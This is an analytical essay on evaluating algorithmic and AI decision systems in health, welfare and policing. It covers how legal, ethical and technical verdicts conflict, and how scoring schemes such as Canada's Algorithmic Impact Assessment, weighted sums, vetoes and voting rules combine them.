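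These reviews cover only tools tested in use, which excludes many products on the market. *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems* (2024) cites a survey by Plana and colleagues, which found that the FDA had approved most machine-learning devices without randomised trials showing they were effective. Some of those devices may work very well. But a hospital can't infer from the success of three in four published trials that three in four products on sale will help, because the tested tools may not be typical.

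### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence of benefit. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by software. The software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

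Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and that the number of readings fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

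Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = .41). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to establish *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed.

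Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the extra detections alone would have raised it to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Doctors may otherwise have found some of those extra cancers at the next screening, in which case earlier treatment might help. Others may never have caused any harm, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

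The best-established benefit is therefore to the screening service. Radiologists, who are in short supply, did far less reading, and the trial ruled out a large increase in missed cancers. This reduction did not depend on whether anyone acted on an alert, because the risk score determined how many radiologists read the images.

Rarity can't explain why MASAI succeeded and Copenhagen did not, because breast cancer was about as rare among the women screened as cardiac arrest was among the emergency calls. Roughly seven in ten women called back for more tests turned out not to have cancer. But a radiologist can look again at a marked area, and further tests over the following days can then show whether the woman has cancer. A dispatcher has to decide within a minute or two, using only the caller's answers.

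MASAI tested one product in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) also describes two other prospective studies, which found smaller gains. In one, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The other took place in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, and AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. Many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

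## Is the disagreement a real conflict, or is one verdict mistaken?

The Copenhagen software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, yet its alerts brought no measurable benefit. The first finding is about the model alone and the second is about dispatchers working with it, so both can be correct and there is no need to choose between them. Other disagreements result from an error and disappear once someone corrects it. It therefore makes sense to look for the cause of a disagreement before trying to settle it.

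### Five sources of disagreement

The invented melanoma tool can illustrate five reasons why verdicts differ.

- *Different things.* Testers pass the model on stored photographs, while an ethics board rejects an insurer's plan to set premiums with it. The testers judged the model and the board judged a use of it, so both can be right.
- *Different times.* A board approves the tool because it expects earlier diagnoses, and a trial two years later finds none. The board made a forecast, which the trial has now overtaken.
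- *Poor measurement.* The manufacturer advertises 99.8% accuracy, but the figure is the share of cleared people who are healthy, and the tool misses one melanoma in five.
- *A curable defect.* A lawyer finds that the clinic sends photographs to the manufacturer without telling patients. The clinic can tell them, or stop sending the photographs, and keep the tool.
- *Conflicting values.* Some patients refuse to be photographed. Photographing them anyway would find more cancers, and no improvement to the software would make that compatible with their refusal.

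Checking for these in the order listed usually takes the least work. Anyone with the documents can compare what two verdicts are about and when people reached them. Checking a measurement may take a new study, though some of the work can come earlier. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions for developers to discuss before they build a predictive tool. They borrow the idea of validity from social science, where a measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture.

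A disagreement can have several sources, and dealing with one may reveal another. For example, the clinic might fix the legal defect by telling patients where their photographs go, and then discover a conflict of values when half of them refuse.

### Sources of disagreement in the earlier cases

| Case | Main source | Where this is arguable |
|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score | Poor measurement: testers checked predictions of cost, although the programme was meant to help the sickest patients. | If the programme's aim was to save money, cost was a reasonable target and the dispute is about values. |
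| Epic's first sepsis model | Poor measurement: Epic's figures relied on billing codes and did not hold up in Michigan. | Many hospitals had neither a legal ruling nor a test of their own, so some verdicts were missing rather than wrong. |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Different things: judges approved the repayment rule, not the use of nationality in the risk model. | The judges later changed their reading of the law, so their earlier verdict may simply have been a mistake. |
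| South Wales Police | Curable defect: the force could write clearer rules and do the missing checks. | People who object to the scanning itself see a conflict of values. |
| Metropolitan Police | Different things: the High Court judged a written policy, while critics judge what happens on the street. | Many of those critics would object however well officers followed the policy. |
| Streams | Curable defect: the hospital could inform patients and share fewer records. | If a safe test had needed more records than patients would accept, values would conflict. |
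| Smart Check | Different times: reviewers approved a forecast, which the pilot did not bear out. | Welfare recipients had objected in principle before there were any results. |
| Copenhagen alerts | Different things: one study tested the model and the other tested its use. | Better training for dispatchers might have cured the problem. |

The Swedish breast-screening trial is not in the table because it produced no such disagreement.

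Conflicting values are not the main source of the disagreement in any of the eight cases, although they are the most plausible alternative explanation in five. These cases may not be typical. They are well documented because a court, regulator or researcher could demonstrate a defect, which is much easier to demonstrate than a conflict of values.

### True, practical and false dilemmas

Values that appear to conflict may be compatible. Whittlestone and colleagues (2019), in a report for the Nuffield Foundation, distinguish three kinds of tension.

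In a *true dilemma*, serving one value necessarily damages the other. Antigone, the heroine of a Greek tragedy, faces one because she cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. A *dilemma in practice* comes from the present limits of technology, time or money. For example, the most accurate models are usually harder to explain, but researchers are developing ways to make them easier to understand without losing accuracy. In a *false dilemma*, people overlook an option that would spare both values, as when a company says it must sacrifice privacy without having studied how else to reach its goal.

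The next step depends on the kind of dilemma. People facing a true dilemma have to decide which value comes first, and Whittlestone and colleagues want the public to take part in that decision. With a dilemma in practice, an organisation can either use the system now and accept the sacrifice, or wait and pay for research.

The boundary between practical and false dilemmas is blurry, because the report recommends waiting for better technology as a way out of both. Much depends on the consequences of the delay. A hospital whose patients may die while it waits has a harder choice than a company that would lose a few months' sales.

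Whittlestone and colleagues illustrate one tension with a hypothetical hospital that gives a company patient data in return for a diagnostic algorithm, and they cite the Royal Free as a recent example. Patients at the hypothetical hospital can hardly give meaningful consent, because nobody can predict how the company will use their data. The Royal Free, however, could have told its patients about the test, so its dilemma looks largely false.

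Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, suggest a way to find such overlooked options. In their training framework for engineers and ethics reviewers, tension between two requirements comes from the measures people choose to meet them. Audit logs, for example, make an organisation more accountable but create privacy risks. Before accepting that trade-off, reviewers should look for a different measure, such as a log that records who opened a patient's file without copying what is in it. Prégent and Grinbaum still expect some tensions to remain, and ask reviewers to justify the priorities they set.

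### Does the system work at all?

If a system brings no benefit, there is nothing to weigh against its harms. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that writers on AI ethics and policy often assume a product does what its seller claims and go straight to making it fair, private or explainable. Some fairness methods, for instance, adjust a model's scores to remove a disadvantage to one group while preserving the order in which the model ranks people. Preserving that order makes sense only if the ranking was informative.

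To show that this assumption is unsafe, Raji and colleagues collected 283 failures between 2012 and 2021 from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in use or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

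A system shown not to work may also be unlawful for that reason, so an apparent conflict between usefulness and legality can turn out to be a failure on both counts. Raji and colleagues point out that under American disparate-impact law, a tool must be adequately predictive before anyone asks whether it discriminates too much. Government decisions must also not be arbitrary, and companies must not mislead consumers about their products.

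Raji and colleagues concede that "working" is hard to define. A seller's specification may be too lenient, and a definition based on what everyone affected expects would bring back all the ethical questions. Choosing a definition involves value judgments, just as choosing a measure of accuracy does.

The 283 cases also can't show how often AI fails, because the researchers selected only failures. AI has become much more capable since 2021, so critics have less reason to assume that a new product doesn't work, but they can still ask for evidence that it helps.

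Arguments based on a product's failures also lose their force when the product improves. More accurate facial recognition would address complaints about false matches, but not the objection to scanning innocent people.

### Do failed predictions make a system illegitimate?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that such failures undermine an organisation's right to use a system. The argument covers systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and let that prediction determine a decision about them, such as a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It does not cover the Copenhagen alerts, because they detected something already happening, or Smart Check, because it learned from the past judgments of city staff.

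The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential systems to study in detail. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could help the person attend instead of detaining them.
- The target may be a poor stand-in for the goal, as cost was for illness in the health-risk score.
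- The training data may not match the people the system judges. In some places that used an American pre-trial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data, so its thresholds led to too many detentions.
- Many events in people's lives are hard for anyone to predict.
- A system may perform worse for some groups, and statistical corrections leave the underlying causes in place.
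- Explaining decisions and hearing appeals properly uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own, because those whose kidneys failed young would have been more likely to get a transplant.

Wang and colleagues then argue that these flaws undermine the systems' legitimacy. The public accepted such systems because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Officials who use a system that breaks those promises are misleading the public and exceeding the power it has given them. The 2023 draft therefore calls these systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers must justify them and critics need not prove harm each time. The abstract of the 2024 version replaces that phrase with the claim that such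 systems fail on their own terms, but it still places the burden of proof on developers.

Eight systems chosen for their importance are a weak basis for a presumption about all the others. The evidence is also uneven. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, Wang and colleagues had only partial or circumstantial evidence of each flaw. They may be right that companies' secrecy and a lack of research explain such gaps, but secrecy does not prove that a flaw exists.

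The link between promises and legitimacy is also questionable. A developer who promises very little can easily keep that promise, and an agency that has promised too much might only need to correct its claims. Wang and colleagues treat keeping promises as a minimum, so they can reply that a system whose developer keeps modest promises may still be illegitimate for other reasons, but they would then need to argue for those reasons separately.

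Defenders of prediction also point out that the alternatives have flaws. Human judgment is inconsistent and often biased, and fixed rules are crude. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some decisions require only a good forecast. For example, whether to carry an umbrella depends on the chance of rain, and carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem that simple. But they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause serious harm. One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, in which chance decides among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

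The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a poor example for Wang and colleagues' argument. They blame it on an algorithm whose decisions parents had no way to challenge. Parents could appeal, but appeals did not protect them while the highest court upheld the repayment rule.

### Insurance prices for men and women

In one insurance case, which involved ordinary statistics rather than AI, accurate prediction did not remove the conflict. A 2004 EU directive banned insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let countries exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law.

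In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption, effective 21 December 2012. The judges did so without finding the statistics wrong. They reasoned that the directive was meant to ensure equal treatment and was based on the premise that men and women are in comparable situations, so an exemption that countries could keep indefinitely worked against its purpose.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 young men, who each cost it an average of €900 a year, and 100 young women, who each cost an average of €500. If it charges both sexes the same price, it needs €700 a year from each customer to cover its costs, so the women pay €200 more than their group's average cost and the men pay €200 less. If 40 women then cancel, the remaining 160 customers cost €120,000 a year and the price rises to €750.

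But if insurers priced by sex, a careful young man would pay €900 because of how other men drive. Better data could make the averages for men and women more precise, but it wouldn't show whether he should pay for a characteristic he did not choose.

Engineering can sometimes reduce the problem. If a device records speed and braking, an insurer can charge for how each customer drives, and sex may then add little to the prediction. Life insurance is harder, because insurers can't measure everything that makes women live longer on average. Even when insurers measure behaviour, men and women may still pay different prices on average. After the ruling, the European Commission's guidance still allowed higher prices for cars with powerful engines, even if more men drive them. Where sex still predicts risk after the insurer has measured everything else it can, lawmakers have to choose between prices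 that reflect risk and prices that ignore sex, and the EU chose the latter.

### Sensitive data in tests for bias

Bias testing creates a conflict within EU law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias that could lead to discrimination. To find out whether a system wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, a tester has to know who belongs to which group. But EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing information about ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies.

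Testers could guess people's ethnicity from their surnames, but the errors would hide some of the bias. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20% of the honest applicants in one group and 10% in another group of the same size, and the tester assigns one in five members of each group to the other. The tester's first group is then 80% real members and 20% members of the other group, so its measured rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%. The other group's measured rate is 12%, so the measured gap is 6 percentage points when the true gap is 10. For groups of equal size, if the tester misplaces a share *e* of each, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*.

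The case for restricting the data is also strong. Records of people's nationality can help auditors detect discrimination, but officials can also use them to discriminate, as the Dutch tax authority did.

The AI Act originally addressed this with an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaced it with a broader one in a new Article 4a. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when this is "strictly necessary". They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be sufficient. They must also limit re-use, secure the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends the exception to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

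Negotiators disagreed over how strict the exception should be. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies warned that the amendments must not weaken fundamental rights. The legal news site Mondaq lists the use of sensitive data for bias detection among their key concerns. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored the "strict necessity" standard.

The exception makes more tests lawful, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reveal their ethnicity. Organisations can reduce the intrusion by having an independent body hold the data and report only the error rates for each group. Even then, that body holds information that some people would prefer nobody to have. The same person may want proof that a system treats her ethnic group fairly and no record of her ethnicity, and better software can't fully satisfy both wishes.

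### When the rules are missing or ignored

Legal, ethical and technical standards can conflict only where they exist. Research on the Dutch digital welfare state suggests that harm often arises where all three are lacking. *Data governance and citizen participation in the digital welfare state* (van Zoonen, 2020) describes Dutch municipalities experimenting with data in an "institutional void", a fast-changing field with few settled rules and little political direction. The experiments had no clear democratic mandate, tended to breach privacy law and often relied on doubtful data. A record marked as fraud might reflect a claimant's trouble with forms or a mistake by the municipality, so a model trained on such records could not reliably predict fraud.

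*The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026) applies the idea to the childcare benefits scandal and to Amsterdam's Top 400, a list of young people whom the city considered at risk of becoming criminals. The city drew on information such as school absence and involvement in domestic violence, even as a victim. In 2016 an algorithm identified 125 minors for the list, and the city did not tell their parents why. Kersing found no prior assessment of the risks to human rights and no adequate check on the quality of the data. On this view, there are no sound verdicts to balance, so the remedy is to develop the missing standards and make them part of officials' daily work.

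Epic's first sepsis model fits this account well, because hospitals used it for years without FDA review and often without testing it themselves. Smart Check fits it badly, because the city had put it through almost every available review.

Kersing's own evidence also complicates the idea of a void. She lists existing legal duties that the authorities broke, including duties to give reasons, act proportionately and follow a fair procedure. Where officials ignore a rule, enforcing it may help more than writing another. By contrast, officials did apply the childcare repayment rule. Her study of the scandal draws on only 15 documents, ten of them news items, which are too few to show how common such voids are.

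Better rules would not end the dispute over the Top 400 either. Kersing reports that leading politicians continued to support risk models for preventing crime despite warnings about discrimination and stigma. Even with accurate data and a proper right of appeal, the city would have to decide whether preventing some crimes justifies monitoring children who have committed no serious offence.

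## What goes wrong when the verdicts are added up?

A city that has to weigh prevented crimes against the monitoring of children could try to put a number on each consideration and compare the totals. An organisation can do the same with a *multi-part assessment*, a single assessment that reaches legal, ethical and technical verdicts on a system. The assessors score each verdict from 0 to 1, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The total is a *weighted sum*:

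Total = (w₁ × law) + (w₂ × ethics) + (w₃ × performance)

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems and gives the legal, ethical and technical verdicts a weight of one third each.

| | Law | Ethics | Performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| System B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

System A wins despite scoring very badly on law, because its other scores make up for it. Decision theorists call this *compensation*. It makes sense for someone choosing a flat, who may accept a longer commute for a lower rent. But in the hospital's case it favours a system that probably breaks the law, and a regulator won't drop an investigation because the ethics board rated the system highly.

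The legal score is also hard to interpret. A 0.2 might mean that System A meets a fifth of its legal requirements, or that the hospital's lawyers give it a one-in-five chance in court. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal accepted three of five complaints against South Wales Police, which would give the force a legal score of two out of five. The force could not have worked out from that score whether it could keep using its cameras.

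### What a weight means

The hospital could give law a larger weight. If ethics and performance share the rest equally, System B overtakes System A once law has more than about 38% of the total weight. A legal failure then lowers the total more, but high scores elsewhere can still make up for it. With a weight of 50% on law, a system that scores 0.2 on law and 1 on both ethics and performance totals 0.6, which beats a system that scores 0.55 on all three.

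The hospital would have to give law an extreme weight to rule out such results. Suppose it wants any system with a legal score of 0.5 to beat any system with a legal score of 0.2. The hardest case is when the first system scores 0 on the other two verdicts and the second scores 1 on both. If *w* is the weight on law, the totals are 0.5*w* and 1 − 0.8*w*, so *w* must be more than about 77%, and the other two verdicts would hardly matter.

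Weights therefore determine how much performance makes up for a given loss on law, which is different from how important law is. That amount also depends on the scale. If assessors score 50% accuracy as 0 and 100% as 1, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02 to the score. If they score 0% accuracy as 0 instead, each point adds only 0.01. With the same weights, accuracy then makes up for twice as much legal failure on the first scale as on the second. An assessor who says that law is "twice as important" as performance hasn't chosen between these trade-offs, and may not want any amount of accuracy to excuse a breach.

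Overlapping questions distort the weights further. The EU's ethics guidelines include accuracy among their requirements, so an assessor who follows them may count it under both ethics and performance. If accuracy determines the whole performance score and half the ethics score, it determines half the total, even though performance is meant to count for only a third.

Many questions also record only that somebody did something, not what resulted. Amsterdam could have ticked a box for every review of Smart Check without improving the pilot's results. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a report from the research institute Data & Society, analyses cases in which the impacts assessors measured did not capture the actual harm. It lists ten components common to all impact assessments and separates "impact" from "harms and redress".

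### Canada's scoring tool

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has required departments to score their automated systems using a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It covers software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit or visa. The score determines the system's *impact level*, and therefore which safeguards apply, but not whether the department may use the system.

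Officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page last updated in May 2026. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, 10 of them for consultation. The calculation then has two steps:

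- If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, officials deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
- The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out how many outside experts must examine a system at each level. The table's last two columns come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024. The government has amended the directive since.

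| Level | Score | Outside experts | Must a human make the final decision? | Who approves the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | No | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | No | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | Yes | The department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | Yes | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

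Suppose a department's new system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, or 79%, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. With 62 points, or 81%, its score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. Under the 2024 rules, that one extra point would have removed the requirement that a human make the final decision.

Mitigation can offset only a limited amount of risk. A system with a raw score of 152, or 90%, falls to 76% after the deduction and remains at Level IV. But the 62 mitigation points needed for the deduction may have little to do with the system's main danger. A department that consulted nobody could still earn up to 67 of the 77 points and qualify.

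Low scores in other areas can also offset a high impact score within the raw score. A system with all 52 points for impact and none for anything else would reach only 31%, or Level II. In practice it would gain points elsewhere, especially if it used personal data, but a simple system that could do serious harm may still end up at a lower level than a complicated one that could do little harm.

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Secretariat decided how many points each question was worth by judging its significance relative to other questions. That is a sensible way to rank concerns, but it doesn't establish that four points of one risk are as bad as four points of another.

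Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the project gets no credit, but for risk questions it treats an unknown risk as a low one. Outside experts are supposed to begin their review by checking the answers, but only for projects at Level II and above. A department that underestimates its risks enough to be placed at Level I therefore avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

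### Two scores for similar software

Two published assessments of machine-learning models for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, show how the scoring works. When new information arrives about a claim, staff may have to recalculate the benefit, and the department had a large backlog of these recalculations. The models predicted whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same, so that the department could close the cases that would change nothing.

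Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a one-off sorting of older claims gave the model a score of 27 and placed it at Level II. The department's later *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a project called Machine Learning Workload, gave a higher score of 30 but a lower rating of Level I. The first project needed an outside review and a public notice, while the second needed neither.

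This is probably because the department used a newer version of the questionnaire, with a higher maximum, for the second project. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page gave the maximum as 126. If that maximum applied to the second project, its 30 points were 24% of it, and three more would have moved the project to Level II. The department had said that the first project was in an area of intense public scrutiny, which added three points, but that the second was not.

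Neither score measures how well the model worked. For the second project, the department answered that the system was "very effective", which added no points. In the first assessment, it estimated that about 10% of recalculations would change a benefit and said the model identified unchanged claims "with an accuracy of 90%". If that means 90% of the claims the model marked as unchanged were in fact unchanged, the department could have done as well by closing claims at random. Claimants who wrongly missed an increase would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900, which the department rated as "little to no" economic impact.

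Projects earn mitigation points mostly for their procedures. The second project earned 29, including 8 for its *audit trail*, the record of what the system did. Five of those 8 came from three closely related questions about whether the trail showed the system's decisions and decision points. The project also earned two points for having a documented process to test its data for bias, whatever the tests found. Staff used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain why the effects on people's rights, equality and privacy would each be small.

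The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) improves the questionnaire by also requiring officials to say whether their tests found differences between groups of clients and whether those differences are justified. But the new text still contains seven numbered questions about the audit trail, and the one on records of modifications largely repeats the one on a log of changes.

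### Minimums, rankings and vetoes

The hospital choosing between Systems A and B could limit compensation. The simplest way is to set a minimum for each verdict and reject any system that misses one. Each minimum is a *veto threshold*, because no score on another criterion can make up for missing it. With minimums of 0.5, System B passes and System A fails on law.

The minimums are partly arbitrary. A system with 0.49 on law and perfect scores elsewhere fails, while one with 0.5 on everything passes. If the hospital raises the minimums to 0.7, both systems fail, and the rule doesn't show which is less bad. Often the right answer is to use neither, but some work has to continue, so the comparison should include the existing method. Amsterdam's caseworkers and Smart Check might both have failed a strict minimum on fairness, but the city still had to screen applications.

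Alternatively, the hospital could rank the criteria and compare the systems on the most important one, moving to the next only if there is a tie. This is called a *lexicographic* rule because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. System B wins by 0.65 to 0.2 if law comes first, but System A wins if ethics or performance does. The choice of first criterion therefore determines the winner, and whether it should be law is a separate question.

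A lexicographic rule ignores the size of the differences. A system that scores 0.66 on law and 0 on everything else beats one that scores 0.65 on law and 1 on everything else. The hospital could treat legal scores within 0.05 of each other as ties, but then the rule can go round in a circle:

| | Law | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| System Y | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| System Z | 0.68 | 0.7 |

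X ties with Y on law and beats it on performance. Y also ties with Z on law and beats it on performance. But Z is 0.08 ahead of X on law, so Z beats X, and each of the three systems loses to one of the others. The problem disappears if the legal verdict is pass or fail, which is also closer to how courts decide.

*Outranking* methods compare options in pairs. The best-known family is ELECTRE, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. In a simple version, one system outranks another if it meets two conditions:

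- The criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, for example 60%.
- It does not fall too far behind on any criterion, for example by more than 0.3.

With equal weights, System A is ahead on two of the three criteria, which together carry 67% of the weight, so it meets the first condition. But it is 0.45 behind on law, so the veto blocks it. System B is ahead only on law, which carries 33% of the weight, so it fails the first condition. Neither system outranks the other, so the hospital gets no recommendation.

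That result may be accurate, since the systems have such different faults. The weights in this version are also closer to what people mean by importance, because a criterion counts in full for whichever system is ahead on it, however small the lead. But the hospital has to choose even more numbers. If it allows a gap of 0.5 instead of 0.3, System A outranks System B.

ELECTRE's veto applies to the gap between two options, so a very poor legal score may not trigger it if the other option's legal score is also poor. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each system with a fixed benchmark. With a benchmark of 0.6 on every criterion and a permitted gap of 0.3, any system that scores below 0.3 on law fails, regardless of how the other systems score. System A then fails and System B passes.

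### Why a vote can contradict itself

The hospital could let three assessors vote instead of using scores. Suppose they agree that the hospital should use a system only if it is lawful, acceptable and effective, but disagree about whether this one is.

| | Lawful? | Acceptable? | Effective? | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assessor 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
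| Assessor 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's verdicts are inconsistent even though each assessor's are consistent. For each condition for use, a majority finds that the system meets it, yet all three assessors vote against using the system. If the hospital follows the votes on the conditions, it will adopt a system that none of its assessors would adopt. If it follows the votes on use, it will reject the system without a reason that most of them accept.

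The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that changing the voting rule can't solve the general problem. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of opinions from each assessor, count every assessor equally, and decide each statement in the same way, using only the assessors' opinions on that statement. When the statements include at least two reasons and a conclusion that is true exactly when both reasons are true, no such rule can always produce consistent group verdicts on all the statements.

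The table shows why. Under these conditions, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many assessors accept it. If two out of three are enough, the group must accept all three reasons and therefore a conclusion that nobody supports. If two are not enough, the group can't find the system lawful. Since it has to reach some verdict, it must find the system unlawful. One assessor would then outvote two, and that rule produces contradictions in other cases.

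Groups can avoid the contradiction by dropping one of the conditions. Requiring unanimity does this, but leaves the hospital with no verdict on any of the reasons. The hospital could instead stop counting everyone equally and leave each question to the relevant specialist. With the same votes in the table, the system then fails on all three counts if Assessor 1 is the lawyer, Assessor 2 the ethicist and Assessor 3 the tester, but passes on all three if Assessor 1 is the tester, Assessor 2 the lawyer and Assessor 3 the ethicist. The hospital therefore has to decide whose judgment counts on which question before anybody votes.

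### The case for simple formulas

Defenders of scoring can point out that unaided judgment has faults too. A panel may be stricter before lunch than after, or go easier on a persuasive developer, and outsiders can't tell how it weighed the evidence. With a published formula, the same answers always produce the same score, and anyone can challenge a particular answer or weight. The criticisms of the Canadian tool in this section are possible only because the government publishes the formula and departments publish their answers.

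Publication also helps people outside government. Kaye describes how Canadian immigration lawyers use the assessments as their main public source on the software that affects their clients. The immigration department published an unusually detailed analysis with one assessment. The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the software categorises applicants. The explanation was the useful part, and a total score would not have revealed these factors.

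There is also strong evidence that simple formulas predict well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with statistical ones, on matters such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts. Grove and colleagues later reviewed 136 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were clearly better in 63 and experts in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 65.

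The weights don't even have to be very good. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes attempts to predict how professors would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. Equal weights can work well when a higher value on each factor predicts a better outcome, and a formula, unlike people, applies them consistently.

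This evidence supports using formulas to predict outcomes that researchers can later observe. The professors eventually rated the students, so Dawes could check which method came closer to their ratings. No later event shows in the same way that a hospital was right to accept a certain loss of privacy for a certain gain in accuracy. Compensation is also less troubling in a forecast, because good grades may offset a poor test score as a sign of how a student will do, whereas good performance does not make an unlawful system lawful.

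However, the evidence does apply to the part of an assessment that is a forecast. A department that wants to predict which systems will cause complaints, errors or successful appeals may do better with a simple score than with a committee's impression. Researchers could test the Canadian tool by checking whether systems at Levels III and IV cause more of these problems than systems at Levels I and II. They would have to allow for the extra safeguards at the higher levels, which should prevent some of the harm the score predicts.

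### Which uses of scores survive

Scores are most defensible when governments use them to decide how closely to examine a system, as Canada does. A government with many projects and few experts has to set priorities, and someone can correct a wrong score later if the answers are public. But low scores on other questions should not offset a serious danger. Canada could place any system with a "very high impact" on people's rights at Level III or above, whatever the other answers are. It could also have outside experts check a random sample of Level I assessments, since departments review these themselves and need an outside review only from Level II upwards.

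A weighted sum can also help an organisation choose between systems that have all passed the minimums. Accuracy can no longer excuse a legal failure at that stage, and the remaining differences may be ones that people are willing to trade, such as a slightly clearer explanation for a slightly faster answer. The assessors should try several sets of weights. If the same system scores highest each time, they don't need to agree on the weights. If the highest-scoring system changes, the choice depends on a disagreement about values, which they should discuss directly.

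Scores can also track a single system over time if the questions and the maximum score stay the same. If they change, as they apparently did between the two Employment Insurance projects, assessors need to rescore the old system with the new questionnaire before comparing results.

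## Should the legal verdict come first?

An organisation that sets a minimum for each verdict still has to decide whether any minimum is absolute. A common view is that the legal minimum is absolute, so an organisation may use a system only if the use is lawful, and ethics then guides what it does within the law. This rule excludes the four of the eight possible combinations of verdicts that include a legal fail, however useful the system is.

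A legal verdict can give a reason to stop but not a reason to proceed, because a lawful practice may still be useless or do harm, as demands for full repayment did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### Hard and soft ethics

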